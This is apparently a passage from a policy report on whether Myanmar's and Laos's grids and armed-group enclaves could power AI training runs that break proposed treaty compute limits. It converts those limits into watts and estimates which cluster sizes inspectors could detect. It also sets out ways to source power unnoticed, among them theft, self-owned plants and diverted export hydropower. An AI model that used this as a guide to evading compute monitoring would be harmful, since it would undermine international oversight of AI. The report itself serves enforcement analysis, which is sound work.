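The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls each year as developers find better algorithms and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast it falls. In one, Epoch AI found that it halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. In another, from 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about four a year.

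The third estimate, about threefold a year, comes from Gundlach and colleagues. Their paper, *The Price of Progress* (2025), studied the price of running models rather than the computation needed to train them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. They got the threefold figure by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This is only indirect evidence about training, and Amodei's estimate is an informed guess, so the close agreement makes the rate look more certain than it is.

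Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling by a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year, matching Grok 4 in mid-2028 would take between 0.8 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 cluster drawing 4 to 11 MW could do that in 90 days, without newer chips. The developer would need access to the improved methods, and frontier companies keep many of theirs secret. Frontier models would also be more capable than Grok 4 by then.

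The power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, and whether that matters depends on what such a model can do. Epoch AI describes the worry that soon after frontier models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough computing power to train such models themselves. How soon depends on the rate of progress. A weak grid protects against this kind of danger only for a time, even if the grid never improves.

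### Treaty limits in watts

The same formula converts the computation limits in AI treaties and laws into power requirements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and Koopmanschap and Barten collected limits from legislation, from the campaign group PauseAI, and from plans led by researchers including Al Ramiah, Miotti, Aguirre, Bilge and Trager. The table shows the facility power needed to reach each limit in 90 days on H100s with 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization.

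| Limit (FLOP) | Where it appears | Power for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 0.5 kW |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues (monitoring begins) | 4.9 kW |
| 10^23 | Bilge; Scher and colleagues (ban on further training of existing models) | 49 kW |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues (ban); Trager and colleagues | 490 kW |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues (ban); PauseAI; EU AI Act ("systemic risk") | 4.9 MW |
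| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 (reporting, since revoked); California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 49 MW |
| 10^27 | Miotti; Aguirre (bans) | 490 MW |

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a million, so whether a weak grid could support a forbidden run depends heavily on which proposal governments adopt. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would forbid only runs that need hundreds of megawatts. The ban at 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues would cover a run on about 325 H100s drawing half a megawatt, roughly the average use of 400 American homes. Such a run would need only about 200 kilowatts on current chips using 8-bit numbers. The draft agreement counts each 8-bit operation in full, so switching to 8-bit numbers would not help a developer stay under the limit.

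Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly to leave room for better algorithms. They would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s need about 24 kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply, and they cost around $500,000 in 2025.

A group could stay below the cluster limit and still break the training ban, but only very slowly. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP with 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, assumptions that Scher and colleagues call optimistic. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, they would take five years.

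Enforcement is hardest for clusters somewhat larger than that. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find 100,000 chips (150 MW if they are H100s) easily and 10,000 (15 MW) fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 (1.5 MW) and think that finding fewer than 100 (150 kW) could be quite difficult. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in 29 days, so a forbidden run could use a cluster that they are unsure inspectors would find.

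Some plans also limit computing speed, which can be converted to power without assuming a run length. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ban on clusters above 10^19 FLOP per second in Miotti's plan and 10^20 in Aguirre's. At 16-bit precision, those limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, or 15 and 150 MW. Miotti's plan also bans training at 10^27 FLOP, but its speed limit would be much stricter in practice, because a cluster running at that limit would need almost eight years at 40 percent utilization to reach 10^27 FLOP.

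Any fixed limit would weaken as training came to need less computation. Scher and colleagues reason that if the computation needed for a given ability drops threefold each year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored must shrink at the same rate. After three years, their limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip, which draws less than a kilowatt. Any grid could supply that, which is one reason their agreement would restrict research into better algorithms as well as the use of chips.

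## How much power can Myanmar's grid and its armed-group areas supply?

Myanmar's power stations have a nominal capacity of 6,725 MW, enough to run about four sites the size of Colossus 2. The national grid delivers about half of that capacity in its best hours and 37 percent, or 2,500 MW, on average.

A training run drawing a steady 100 MW would take 4 percent of that average and 3 percent of the 3,400 MW available at the peak. A government willing to leave other customers without power could supply the run fairly easily. A site drawing a full gigawatt would take 40 percent of the average and 29 percent of the peak.

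Myanmar's existing customers already get less electricity than they need. In March 2026 the electricity ministry put average daily demand at 4,660 MW and said it could distribute about 3,600 MW, or 77 percent of that (Eleven Media, *Rolling Power Distribution to Be Implemented Amid Rising Electricity Demand*, 2026). A new 100 MW load would have widened the gap from about 1,060 MW to 1,160 MW. *In the Dark* (Seong, Myint and Aliyev, World Bank, 2023) puts the 2019 shortage at only about 300 MW.

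### The decline since 2021

The grid was growing quickly until the army seized power in February 2021. The *Myanmar Energy Sector Update* by Myint, Seong and colleagues (2024), also at the World Bank, reports that annual output rose from 15,965 to 23,643 gigawatt-hours between the 2015/16 and 2020/21 fiscal years. The load reached a record in May 2021. By early 2024, operating capacity had fallen to its 2015 level.

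The later figures in the table come from the government, as reported by news outlets including Radio Free Asia (*Myanmar power output dims by one-third under junta rule*, 2024) and Mizzima (2024).

| Date | Output (MW) | Stated demand (MW) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 3,997 | | Myint and colleagues |
| November 2021 | 3,589 | | Radio Free Asia |
| May 2024 | 2,800 | 5,443 | Mizzima |
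| November 2024 | 2,376 | | Radio Free Asia |
| January 2026 | 3,400 | | Eleven Myanmar |
| March 2026 | 3,600 | 4,660 | Eleven Media |

Myanmar's grid has recovered much of its lost output. At its January 2026 rate of 60 gigawatt-hours a day, it would generate 21,900 gigawatt-hours in a year, 7 percent below the 2020/21 level. This estimate is probably too high, because January comes soon after the rains have filled the reservoirs.

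The demand figures are less trustworthy. The ministry says demand grows about 15 percent a year. At that rate, it would have risen from 5,443 MW in May 2024 to about 7,000 MW by March 2026, far above the 4,660 MW the ministry announced. Meters cannot record unmet demand, so each figure is an estimate, and the ministry may have used different methods or compared a heatwave with an ordinary day. Output data have problems too. In 2025 the government said generating capacity had dropped by nearly half since before 2021, while its website showed output little changed since 2018, according to The Star's *War-torn Myanmar embraces solar to tackle power crisis*.

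### Rationing in late 2026

The rotation that began on October 5, 2026 varies widely by region. In Yangon, the largest city, the utility divides customers into two groups, which take four-hour turns between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. Both groups get power overnight, according to a 2026 report by DVB, a Burmese news organization. Each customer should therefore have electricity for 16 hours a day, twice as much as in January 2025, when the city had four hours on and eight off.

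Ayeyarwady, the delta region west of Yangon, is divided into four groups, and each gets two hours of power followed by six without. That is six hours of power a day, and only about 28 percent of the region's households have electricity at all, according to DVB's report on the region's power cuts (2026). Ten days after this schedule started, however, a headline in Myanmar Energy Monitor's *Power and electricity*, a running list of energy news, put supply in the delta town of Myaungmya at only 15 minutes a day.

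Outage schedules fail because operators also have to make unplanned cuts when demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency starts to drop. In Seong and colleagues' hour-by-hour example from December 31, 2022, the grid was shedding 37 percent of demand at 1 p.m., which included 800 MW of planned cuts and 478 MW of unplanned cuts to control frequency. December is normally an easy month for the grid, because reservoirs are full and people need little air conditioning.

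The supply can trip again when power returns, because many households now own battery systems that start charging immediately, just as everyone switches on their appliances. In November 2026 the ministry asked people to turn off their switches during cuts and turn them back on one at a time. A training cluster on an ordinary connection would need its own backup power to keep running through these interruptions.

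The ministry expects a 30 percent shortfall in the coming hot season, according to Myanmar Energy Monitor. DVB (2026) reported that the deputy electricity minister, Aye Kyaw, told parliament on November 11 that regular supply might not arrive until 2035 or 2045. Seong and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the country would have to add 300 to 500 MW every year until 2030 just to keep supply at the same level.

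### Customers who escape the cuts

Some customers get power around the clock. The government built the gas plant that opened in January 2026, which burns liquefied natural gas (LNG) delivered by ship, to keep Yangon's industrial zones running 24 hours a day. Power sent from the plant over direct lines is exempt from rationing. In Mon State, in the southeast, 19 business groups reportedly have a 24-hour supply too. A data center with connections in the ministry could ask for the same treatment, and a 100 MW training run would use a fifth of the LNG plant's 500 MW.

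The electricity would also be expensive. Large industrial customers pay 900 kyats per kilowatt-hour. Xinhua's *Myanmar introduces discounted nighttime electricity tariffs for large industries* (2026) describes a discount to 600 kyats between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. At the article's exchange rate, electricity for a 90-day, 100 MW run would cost about $86 million. Even at 900 kyats, selling LNG power to industrial zones loses money, according to the chairman of Yangon's utility. The discount is meant to free up daytime power for the public, which suggests that the grid is least strained late at night.

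Priorities can also change. Myint and colleagues found that in 2024 industrial zones got less than two hours of grid power a day because households came first. Households' share of national consumption rose from 56 percent in 2021 to 68 percent in November 2024, according to The Nation's *Myanmar meets less than 50% of power demand*. A developer relying on an exemption could lose it before the training run ended.

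### Why the power stations deliver so little

By 2023 available capacity had fallen by more than 2,500 MW, and gas plants accounted for much of the loss. Nearly half of it came from the withdrawal of one company, Hong Kong-based VPower, which had 1,310 MW of gas plants in Myanmar in early 2021 and only 109 MW in 2023. In July 2021 it shut two LNG plants in Yangon, totaling 750 MW, and blamed the falling currency, the country's shortage of foreign exchange and the high price of LNG. The plant that opened in 2026 also runs on imported fuel, so the same pressures could close it.

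Myanmar's gas fields are running down, and the multinational companies that were developing new ones have left. The government keeps exporting gas to China and Thailand because it needs the foreign currency. In May 2024, a gas shortage reduced the grid's available power by 446 MW. Myint and colleagues found that almost all the state-owned gas plants were idle that year, though they still worked. The government sent its limited fuel to private plants, which used it more efficiently.

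Hydropower makes up about half of installed capacity, at 3,262 MW. It produced 9,070 gigawatt-hours in 2022/23, an average of 1,035 MW. Operators ran the dams harder to make up for the closed gas plants, and used so much water in the 2021 rainy season that reservoirs were very low by January 2022. The heavy use also wore out equipment, causing cracks and vibrating turbines, and four units had to stop for maintenance in mid-2022. The largest dam, Yeywa, runs at 40 to 60 percent of its 790 MW capacity.

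In May 2024 low rainfall cut the dams' output by about another 350 MW. Each hot season the ministry has to make its stored water last until June. In early 2026 it released extra water so that students could study at night for the university entrance exams, and began rationing when the exams ended. A 90-day training run starting in March would fall entirely within the worst part of the year.

The war has cut many power stations off from their customers. The authorities counted 229 attacks on the grid between February 2021 and April 2023. In January 2025 the ministry attributed a shortfall of 1,009 MW to the destruction of 14 transmission links, according to The Star's *Myanmar junta says rebel attacks and gas shortages worsen power crisis* (2025). Repairs can restore a lot of power at once. The line from Taungoo to Tharyarkone restored 200 MW when it reopened in November 2026, enough for two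 100 MW training runs. But repair crews risk landmines and assault, and some have died.

A power station cut off from the grid could in principle supply a cluster nearby. Fighting destroyed the lines from the three Baluchaung dams, which have a combined capacity of 243 MW and used to supply the capital. As of 2024, two had stopped and the third ran occasionally, probably for local customers. A cluster beside such a dam would compete with almost nobody for its electricity, so headroom there could be positive even while it is negative nationally. However, maintenance is difficult because engineers struggle to reach the site.

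Theft adds to the damage. In September 2026 the ministry blamed system breakdowns on thieves who had taken parts from transmission towers. In Thaketa, a township of Yangon, a fifth of the electricity the utility supplies is lost, according to DVB's report on the township's losses (2026). A Yangon plastics factory had to repay more than 7 billion kyats for stolen electricity after the utility eventually noticed. At 900 kyats per kWh, and assuming the sum included no fine, that would be about 7,800 MWh, or nearly 1 MW for a whole year. Evidently a user can take about a megawatt from this grid without paying, at least for a time.

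Money is the remaining problem. After the coup, customers across the country refused to pay their electricity bills, and the unpaid share reached 45 percent in November 2021. The falling currency also raised the cost of power that the government buys at dollar-linked prices. Investors stayed away, and developers built only one of the 30 solar plants put out to tender in 2020. Sanctions made repairs harder, and a new 135 MW gas plant at Kyauk Phyu started late and ran intermittently because the turbine's manufacturer could not provide technical support or spare parts.

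### What happened when Thailand cut the power

Using satellite measurements of light at night, Seong and colleagues found that Yangon's industrial zones grew darker in 2022 while the trading zones on the Thai and Chinese borders grew brighter. The border zones can draw electricity from either side of the border, and several are in areas run by militias or ethnic armies.

Some of these areas also host scam centers, compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. On February 5, 2025, Thailand tried to shut them down by cutting off the electricity it supplied at five border points. Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) reports that the total was 20.37 MW. Those lines served the towns of Tachileik, Myawaddy and Payathonzu as well as the compounds. They could barely have supplied a 20 MW cluster, and only if no one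 else had used the power.

The compounds coped better than the towns. In Shwe Kokko, an enclave that a Chinese company runs with a militia, a reporter found the lights still on that night, probably powered by generators. In Payathonzu, a resident had seen big generators arrive over the previous two days. The generators kept the scam centers running while local businesses stopped, according to The Nation's *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar* (2025). Hospitals in Myawaddy turned to solar panels, and a rescue worker there later estimated that three in four residents relied on them.

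The compounds had good reason to be prepared. Thailand had already cut power to Shwe Kokko in June 2023 at the request of Myanmar's government (Strangio 2023, *Thailand Cuts Power Supply to Criminal Hub After Request From Military Junta*). A militia officer said supply had also been intermittent for months before the 2025 cut.

This precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a small cluster by disconnecting it, but it is weaker evidence about a large one. Three towns and their compounds had shared 20 MW, so each compound probably needed only a few megawatts, though none of the reports gives the size of the generators. Thailand also stopped selling fuel for the generators. A cluster of tens of megawatts would need far more fuel, in regular deliveries that a neighboring country could see and block.

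### The Wa army's own power station

The United Wa State Army governs one territory on the Chinese border and another near Thailand. In November 2025 it began running a coal-fired power station in the southern territory, 19 kilometers from the Thai border. According to the Shan Human Rights Foundation's *New coal-fired power plant in Mong Hsat* (2026), the station supplies a military base, a training school and factories that make weapons and rubber.

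The station's planned capacity was 30 MW. No measurement of its actual output seems to be available, and the army's existing customers use some of the power. About 150 workers built the station under Chinese technicians. Global Energy Monitor's *Wan Hoong power station* uses satellite images to date the start of physical construction to the second half of 2023, so the work took a little over two years. Trucks bring coal from a new open-pit mine 35 kilometers away. Recent images also show many solar panels beside the plant.

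If it delivers 30 MW, this station produces about 50% more power than Thailand stopped supplying at all five border points. It is also much harder to cut off, because the Wa army owns the plant and has coal within a short drive, and no government police operate there. Outsiders could still withhold spare parts or technicians, or object to the pollution. In 2001 residents of a Thai border town blocked trucks carrying equipment for an earlier 12 MW Wa plant, and the project collapsed, but they had no opportunity to block equipment for this one.

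### Electricity from China

The northern Wa territory and neighboring Kokang, which another ethnic army controls, get electricity from China. As of 2024 the connections were only medium-voltage, and no high-voltage line could carry large amounts of power from Yunnan province into Myanmar's national grid.

Cangyuan County Development and Reform Bureau's *沧源佤族自治县“十四五”绿色能源发展规划* (2023) lists one 35-kilovolt line and five 10-kilovolt lines from this Chinese border county to eight customers in Wa State. A 35-kilovolt line typically carries up to about 10 MW and a 10-kilovolt line about 2 MW, though short lines can carry more, so the county could supply roughly 20 MW. The plan's target for annual sales to Myanmar must be a misprint, because it is only 12,000 kilowatt-hours, about what one American home uses.

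Cangyuan could not have sent much more. The whole county used 292 million kilowatt-hours in 2020, an average of 33 MW. But the plan included a new 220-kilovolt substation and two 110-kilovolt lines into Wa State, one of them 100 kilometers long and ending at a mining area. A 110-kilovolt line can typically carry several tens of megawatts. If China has built these, the Wa supply could be several times larger now. Other Chinese counties border Wa State, so Cangyuan's lines are only part of the total.

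No similar description of Kokang's supply has turned up, but the Kokang army acts as an electricity authority. In November 2026 it ordered households in two towns outside Kokang to switch to prepaid meters.

Chinese customs data set an upper limit for all these areas together. China exported 2.39 billion kilowatt-hours to Southeast Asia in the first half of 2026, according to Indexbox's *Myanmar Leads Surge in China's Power Exports to ASEAN* (2026). That is an average of 550 MW, shared among every country in the region that buys from China. Exports to Myanmar rose 88 percent in the first ten months of the year. The totals do not show how much went to the border areas and how much to the national grid.

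The largest source of electricity in armed-group territory may be Shweli 1, a 600 MW dam near the Chinese border. Of its capacity, 200 MW goes to China and 400 MW to Myanmar's grid. By June 2024 ethnic armed groups controlled the surrounding area, but the dam kept generating because its operators ran it remotely from China. Myanmar's share alone would exceed the 260 to 305 MW estimated for GPT-6 Astra's training run. An armed group could stop that power from reaching the national grid by bringing down a line. To use it for a data center, the group would probably need the consent of the Chinese operators, who could shut off the turbines remotely.

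## How much of Laos's hydropower could a training cluster use?

Laos generates far more electricity than its eight million people use. Paramasivam (2026) reports in *Laos’ RM6.5 Billion Power Generation Fuels Regional Energy Hub Ambition* that the country's power stations produced 26.67 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026. That is an average of about 6,100 MW, roughly two and a half times what Myanmar's national grid delivers.

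Foreign buyers take about three quarters of Laos's output. Water Power Magazine puts exports in 2025 at 40.8 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 4,660 MW. That could run two or three sites the size of Colossus 2 at full power.

Very little of this power is available to a customer inside Laos. The domestic grid's highest output is 2,674 MW, less than Myanmar's. The grid has a surplus in the rainy season but must import power from Thailand in the dry season.

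Published totals for Laos's installed capacity differ. The Laotian Times' *Lao Electricity Exports to Vietnam Surge as Regional Energy Trade Expands* (2026) gives 12.4 GW for 2025, but that figure counts only hydropower. Water Power Magazine gives a total of 12.3 GW, which seems to leave out wind, solar and small dams. The magazine also lists 10.4 GW of large hydropower, 1.9 GW of coal and 2 GW of other renewables, which add up to 14.3 GW, and its percentages fit that higher total.

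### Two separate sets of power lines

Laos has one network of power lines for its own customers and another that runs directly from power stations to foreign buyers. *A Resilient Power System and Power Market in Lao PDR* (Yogo and Sudo, 2024) reports that the two do not connect anywhere inside the country. In 2023, only 4,491 MW of the 11,651 MW of installed capacity supplied the domestic network, according to figures in the Ministry of Energy and Mines' *Lao PDR’s Power Sector Development and Planning* (2024).

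Private companies own many of the export lines. The Monsoon wind farm in southern Laos, for example, sends all its 600 MW to Vietnam over its own 500-kilovolt line. A former expert at the state utility, Électricité du Laos (EDL), described the local share as "zero" in The Straits Times' *Lights out in Laos as electricity exports surge* (2026).

Joining the two networks would take more than a short cable, because grids that exchange alternating current directly have to keep all their generators in step. Laos's domestic grid exchanges power with Thailand's, and the ministry says the Lao grid cannot yet run in step with other neighbors' grids. A power station that serves Vietnam runs in step with Vietnam's grid, so connecting it to the Lao grid as well would link the Thai and Vietnamese systems through Laos.

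Engineers could avoid this by disconnecting the station from Vietnam first. They could also build converters that turn alternating current into direct current and back, but the ministry lists their high cost as an obstacle. Operators even keep parts of the domestic network separate because those parts link to different countries.

Export contracts are the other barrier. Yogo and Sudo recommend merging the two networks so that any power station could sell to customers on either side of the border. They conclude this would be difficult until the current contracts end, because those contracts assume separate lines.

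### What the domestic grid can spare

EDL manages 110 generation sources with a combined capacity of 5,075 MW, according to the state news agency KPL's *EDL Reviews First-Half 2026 Performance, Sets Priorities for Year-End* (2026). Their highest output is 2,674 MW, or 53 percent of capacity. Part of the gap is seasonal, since dams cannot run at full power when water is low. In the rainy season, some dams could generate more than customers and power lines can take.

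Domestic demand peaked at about 1,800 MW on August 4, 2022. No later peak measurement seems to be available, but annual consumption rose by about 11 percent the following year. In 2021, the government forecast a peak of 2,541 MW in 2030.

Supply varies from month to month. In August and September 2022, according to Yogo and Sudo, the power stations on the domestic grid could have generated about 1,800 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month, and 800 to 900 GWh of that had no domestic buyer. That surplus equals a steady 1,100 to 1,200 MW, enough for a site like Abilene.

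Laos could not export all of this surplus, because its links to Thailand can carry only about 600 GWh a month. The remaining 200 to 300 GWh a month was equivalent to an average of 270 to 410 MW. A cluster could have used that power without taking any from Lao households or Thai buyers. GPT-6 Astra's training run averaged an estimated 195 to 230 MW, so the unsold surplus would have covered it during the rainy season.

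From December to May, the same stations could generate only 800 to 900 GWh a month, about as much as the country used. Not all of that power reached customers, because the 230-kilovolt line from the northern dams to Vientiane, the capital, cannot carry everything the north produces. EDL imported the difference from Thailand. A cluster in the north could avoid this bottleneck, but only by using power that the north can spare.

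An EDL adviser told the South China Morning Post (2024) that the utility needed up to 600 MW of extra capacity at peak hours. The domestic grid has therefore ranged from more than 1,000 MW of spare capacity in the rainy season to a shortage of about 600 MW in the dry season.

The International Trade Administration's *Laos Country Commercial Guide* reports that Laos spent more than $177 million on seasonal electricity imports in 2024. It attributes them to underinvestment in the grid, since the country as a whole had plenty of power. Laos imported only about 600 GWh in 2025. A cluster drawing a steady 100 MW would use 438 GWh over six dry months, so it could raise the import bill by up to about 70 percent.

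Sources disagree about whether the domestic grid imports more electricity than it exports over a full year. The EDL adviser said it had been a net importer since 2021, while Yogo and Sudo date the change to 2023. The ministry reported 4,251 GWh of exports and 1,761 GWh of imports for 2023, but it may be counting sales to Cambodia and other countries that the other sources leave out.

A developer could time a training run for the rainy season. The surplus in Yogo and Sudo's figures is clearest in August and September, so a 90-day run would need the surplus to last about a month longer. After the run, the cluster would have to shut down or pay for imported power until the next rainy season. Commercial developers would rarely accept that, but a group with no better site might.

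### Is the surplus growing or shrinking?

New power stations are adding to the domestic supply. The 480 MW Nam Ngum 3 dam officially began operating on December 4, 2026, according to The Star's *Laos' Nam Ngum 3 hydro plant starts operation, boosting energy supply* (2026). It serves the domestic grid and should reduce imports. The government also plans 680 MW of solar power at 12 sites under an emergency program for 2025 to 2027, the Vientiane Times reports, though only 50 MW was running at the time of the report.

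Solar capacity overstates the power a training cluster could use. A new solar farm in northern Laos with a capacity of about 1 GW should produce 1.65 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 188 MW. At the same rate, the 680 MW program would average about 130 MW and generate power only in daylight.

Other customers are competing for the surplus. Singapore's Tuas Power signed a memorandum in 2026 to explore buying up to 500 MW of Lao hydropower for 5 to 15 years, according to Enerdata's *Tuas Power explores 500 MW/year electricity import agreement from Lao PDR* (2026). The ministry has also planned a line that could send 300 MW to Myanmar.

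The biggest change is a 500-kilovolt line to China that opened on April 20, 2026. It raised the amount of power the two countries can exchange from 50 to 1,500 MW (Vientiane Times, 2026). Laos can now send China some of the rainy-season power that had no buyer in 2022.

The line can also carry power into Laos. Enerdata (2026) puts its capacity at 1.5 GW in both directions, and its operators expect to send only 3 billion kilowatt-hours a year along it, an average of 340 MW. A data center near the Lao end could in principle draw several hundred megawatts from China throughout the dry season. This may be the easiest way to supply a very large site in Laos, but China could cut off the power. The Lao section belongs to a transmission company that EDL and China Southern Power Grid own jointly, according to The Laotian Times' *Laos-China 500 kV Power Transmission Line Now Operational* (2026).

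Most customers in Laos have a much weaker connection. Much of the local distribution network dates from the 1970s. A clinic in Vientiane loses power two or three times a week, and a ventilator at one of the city's main public hospitals stopped during a power cut. A large cluster would need its own high-voltage substation.

### Électricité du Laos and its debts

EDL buys electricity in dollars and sells it to Lao customers in kip. The kip fell from about 11,000 to the dollar at the end of 2021 to about 21,600 at the end of 2025, so the same power now costs EDL nearly twice as many kip. Household prices remain below cost despite large increases, according to the IMF's *Lao People’s Democratic Republic 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), which calls the utility "highly indebted". Government agencies are also behind on their bills.

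The seasons make the losses worse. Many domestic dams have *take-or-pay* contracts, which oblige EDL to pay for power they could generate even if nobody needs it. In the rainy season EDL pays for electricity it cannot sell, and in the dry season it buys more from Thailand. Its exchange contract with the Thai utility EGAT sets similar prices for imports and exports as long as they balance over the year. EDL gets a lower price for any net exports and pays a higher price for any net imports.

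A cluster running all year would reduce EDL's exports in the rainy season and make it buy more of that contract's expensive imports in the dry season. A cluster that ran only in the rainy season would suit EDL much better, because EDL would already have paid for the power and almost any price would improve its finances. The utility sold electricity to cryptocurrency miners for similar reasons.

In the first half of 2026, EDL bought 9,089 GWh of electricity but sold only 8,246 GWh, including exports. The unsold electricity averaged about 194 MW, close to the low estimate for GPT-6 Astra's average draw. Better power lines could recover part of it, but EDL has little money to build them. In 2025 the Chinese state company PowerChina took legal action against EDL for $555 million in unpaid dues for a group of dams on the Nam Ou river, according to Reccessary's *How Laos’ role as Southeast Asia’s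 ‘battery’ is changing*.

The government cannot afford to rescue its utility. The IMF considers Laos to be in debt distress, and the country depends on China to keep letting it defer debt payments. A developer who paid in dollars and built its own substation would be an attractive customer. The IMF also describes corruption as pervasive, so a developer without a legitimate purpose might still get a connection.

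### Power stations as large as an AI site

Several power stations in Laos, built or planned, are about as large as the biggest AI sites.

| Station | Capacity (MW) | Owners | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hongsa (coal) | 1,878 | Thai companies Banpu and Ratch; Lao state | Thailand |
| Luang Prabang (dam, due in 2030) | 1,460 | Lao state and PetroVietnam Power, as of 2021 | Thailand and Vietnam, as of 2021 |
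| Xayaburi (dam) | nearly 1,300 | mostly Thai companies | Thailand |
| Pak Beng (dam, planned) | 912 | Chinese majority, Thai minority | Thailand |

The details for Luang Prabang come from The Star's *Preparations for Luang Prabang Mekong hydropower plant in Laos nearly complete* (2021) and may have changed. Thai investors have a share in 16 operating projects with a combined capacity of 7,689 MW, according to The Star's *Thai investment remains key driver of Laos’ energy sector growth* (2026). That is more than half of Laos's total capacity.

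Hongsa is the best match for a training cluster because it burns coal and so does not depend on rain. Coal supplied 25 percent of Laos's electricity in 2025, or about 13.9 billion kilowatt-hours by Water Power Magazine's figures. Hongsa appears to be the only large coal-fired station in the country, so it must have averaged about 1,600 MW, or 85 percent of its capacity. That is about what Colossus 2 would need at its peak. But 1,803 MW of Hongsa's capacity is for export, leaving only 75 MW for use in Laos.

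Hydropower output varies over the year. Large hydropower in Laos averaged about 44 percent of its capacity in 2025, so a dam rated at more than a gigawatt may deliver well under a gigawatt for months. As a group, export dams have steadier output than domestic ones because many have large reservoirs that save water for the dry season. Most of the country's most reliable hydropower is therefore under contract to foreign buyers.

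### What would it take to divert a gigawatt?

The simplest physical arrangement would be to build the data center beside the power station and connect it at the station's switchyard, so that it took power before the export line. The station could stay synchronized with the Thai grid, which would receive less electricity, and the developer would not need to connect the two Lao networks. Moving a gigawatt from Hongsa to Vientiane instead would require a new high-voltage line and substations. Building such a line need not take long, since work on the 1.5 GW line to China began in February 2025 and engineers first connected it a year later.

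The contract is harder to deal with. A developer could ask the foreign buyer to give up its share in return for payment. Laos earned about $2.6 billion from 38 billion kilowatt-hours of exports in 2024, or 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity for a site averaging 750 MW would cost about $450 million a year. (A 90-day run at 100 MW would cost about $15 million, compared with $86 million at Myanmar's industrial rates.)

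The price of electricity alone would not stop a rich developer. A gigawatt would supply about 670,000 H100s, which would cost around $20 billion at 2025 prices. Paying twice the export price for power would add $450 million a year, a little over 2 percent of the cost of the chips.

But the foreign buyer may refuse to sell because it needs the electricity. Vietnam bought nearly 120 percent more power from Laos in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In May its government ordered officials to import more to avoid shortages, according to the Vientiane Times' *Vietnam turns to Laos for electricity to prevent power shortage*. Thailand might be more flexible in the long run because it is investing heavily in solar power, but for now it would have to replace Hongsa's output with expensive imported gas.

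The Lao government could break a power purchase contract, but it would have a lot to lose. Electricity exports in 2024 were worth about 16 percent of the country's economic output. Foreign investors finance the power stations on the basis of long-term purchase agreements, often with a government guarantee. If Laos broke an agreement, it could face claims from the owners and lenders and find it much harder to finance the next dam.

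Thailand could also retaliate. It sells Laos $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion of fuel a year, according to The Laotian Times' *Laos, Thailand Expand Energy Cooperation as Power Trade Grows* (2026), as well as electricity that Laos relies on in the dry season. Vietnam supplies power to several Lao localities that the domestic grid cannot serve, according to VCCI, Vietnam's chamber of commerce. Grid operators in either country would see the loss of a gigawatt within seconds, so neither would need inspectors to detect it.

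A developer willing to wait could seek power from a dam whose contract is about to expire. The Houay Ho dam is due to pass to the state in 2029, and the much larger Nam Theun 2 (roughly 1,000 MW) in 2035. EDL has already asked the government to consider moving dams with expired concessions from export to domestic supply, according to the Vientiane Times (2025). The utility wants them to lower its costs and improve energy security, so a data center would have to compete with ordinary customers for the power.

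A cluster's operator could also reserve the output of a station that is not yet operating. In early 2026, Laos had 3,657 MW of hydropower under construction and another 3,899 MW that developers had announced but not yet taken to the permit stage. Large dams take years to build, though. Preparatory work at Luang Prabang was 80 percent complete in March 2021, and the dam will not generate power until about 2030.

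All of these routes to a gigawatt require a government's consent, and usually a neighboring country's too. Laos has enough electricity for a frontier training run, but a developer could not take it unnoticed the way a factory in Yangon took a megawatt.

### Data center plans and the Golden Triangle

In its investment plan for 2026 to 2030, the Lao government names data centers and AI among the industries it hopes to attract, according to The Star's *Laos eyes data centres, AI in investment push* (2026). It wants to rely less on projects that exploit natural resources.

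The known projects are at an early stage. KPL's *Laos Moves Toward AI Future with Green-Powered Infrastructure Project* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the National Data Center, a government body, signed a memorandum with the company Silicon Tech Park (Lao) to study AI infrastructure powered by renewable energy. The study covers an AI special economic zone of more than 150 hectares in Vientiane, according to The Star's *Laos to develop AI infrastructure with green energy* (2025). In June 2025, the technology ministry commissioned a six-month study of a national data center for government records, which would probably be much smaller. None of the announcements gives a power requirement, and no large AI data center appears to be under construction.

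The Golden Triangle special economic zone is the place in Laos most like the enclaves on Myanmar's border. It is a casino district on the Mekong in Tonpheung, across the river from Thailand and Myanmar, and a Chinese-led company runs it under a long lease. Police and journalists have linked it to online scams. No figure for the zone's own electricity supply seems to be public.

The closest available evidence is a 115-kilovolt line from Tonpheung to the Myanmar town of Tachileik, which has exported 30 MW. That is more than the 20 MW that Thailand withdrew from all five border points. The Nation's *Tachileik city turns to Laos for power supply after Thai govt action* (2025) reports that when Thailand cut off Tachileik in February 2025, a Thai provincial governor expected the town to switch fully to Lao power within one or two days. If EDL sent the same 30 MW to a customer inside the zone, Tachileik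 would lose that supply. The ministry plans a 230-kilovolt link between Tonpheung and Thailand in 2030, which could bring much more power into the district.

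## What can the grids of breakaway regions and conflict states supply?

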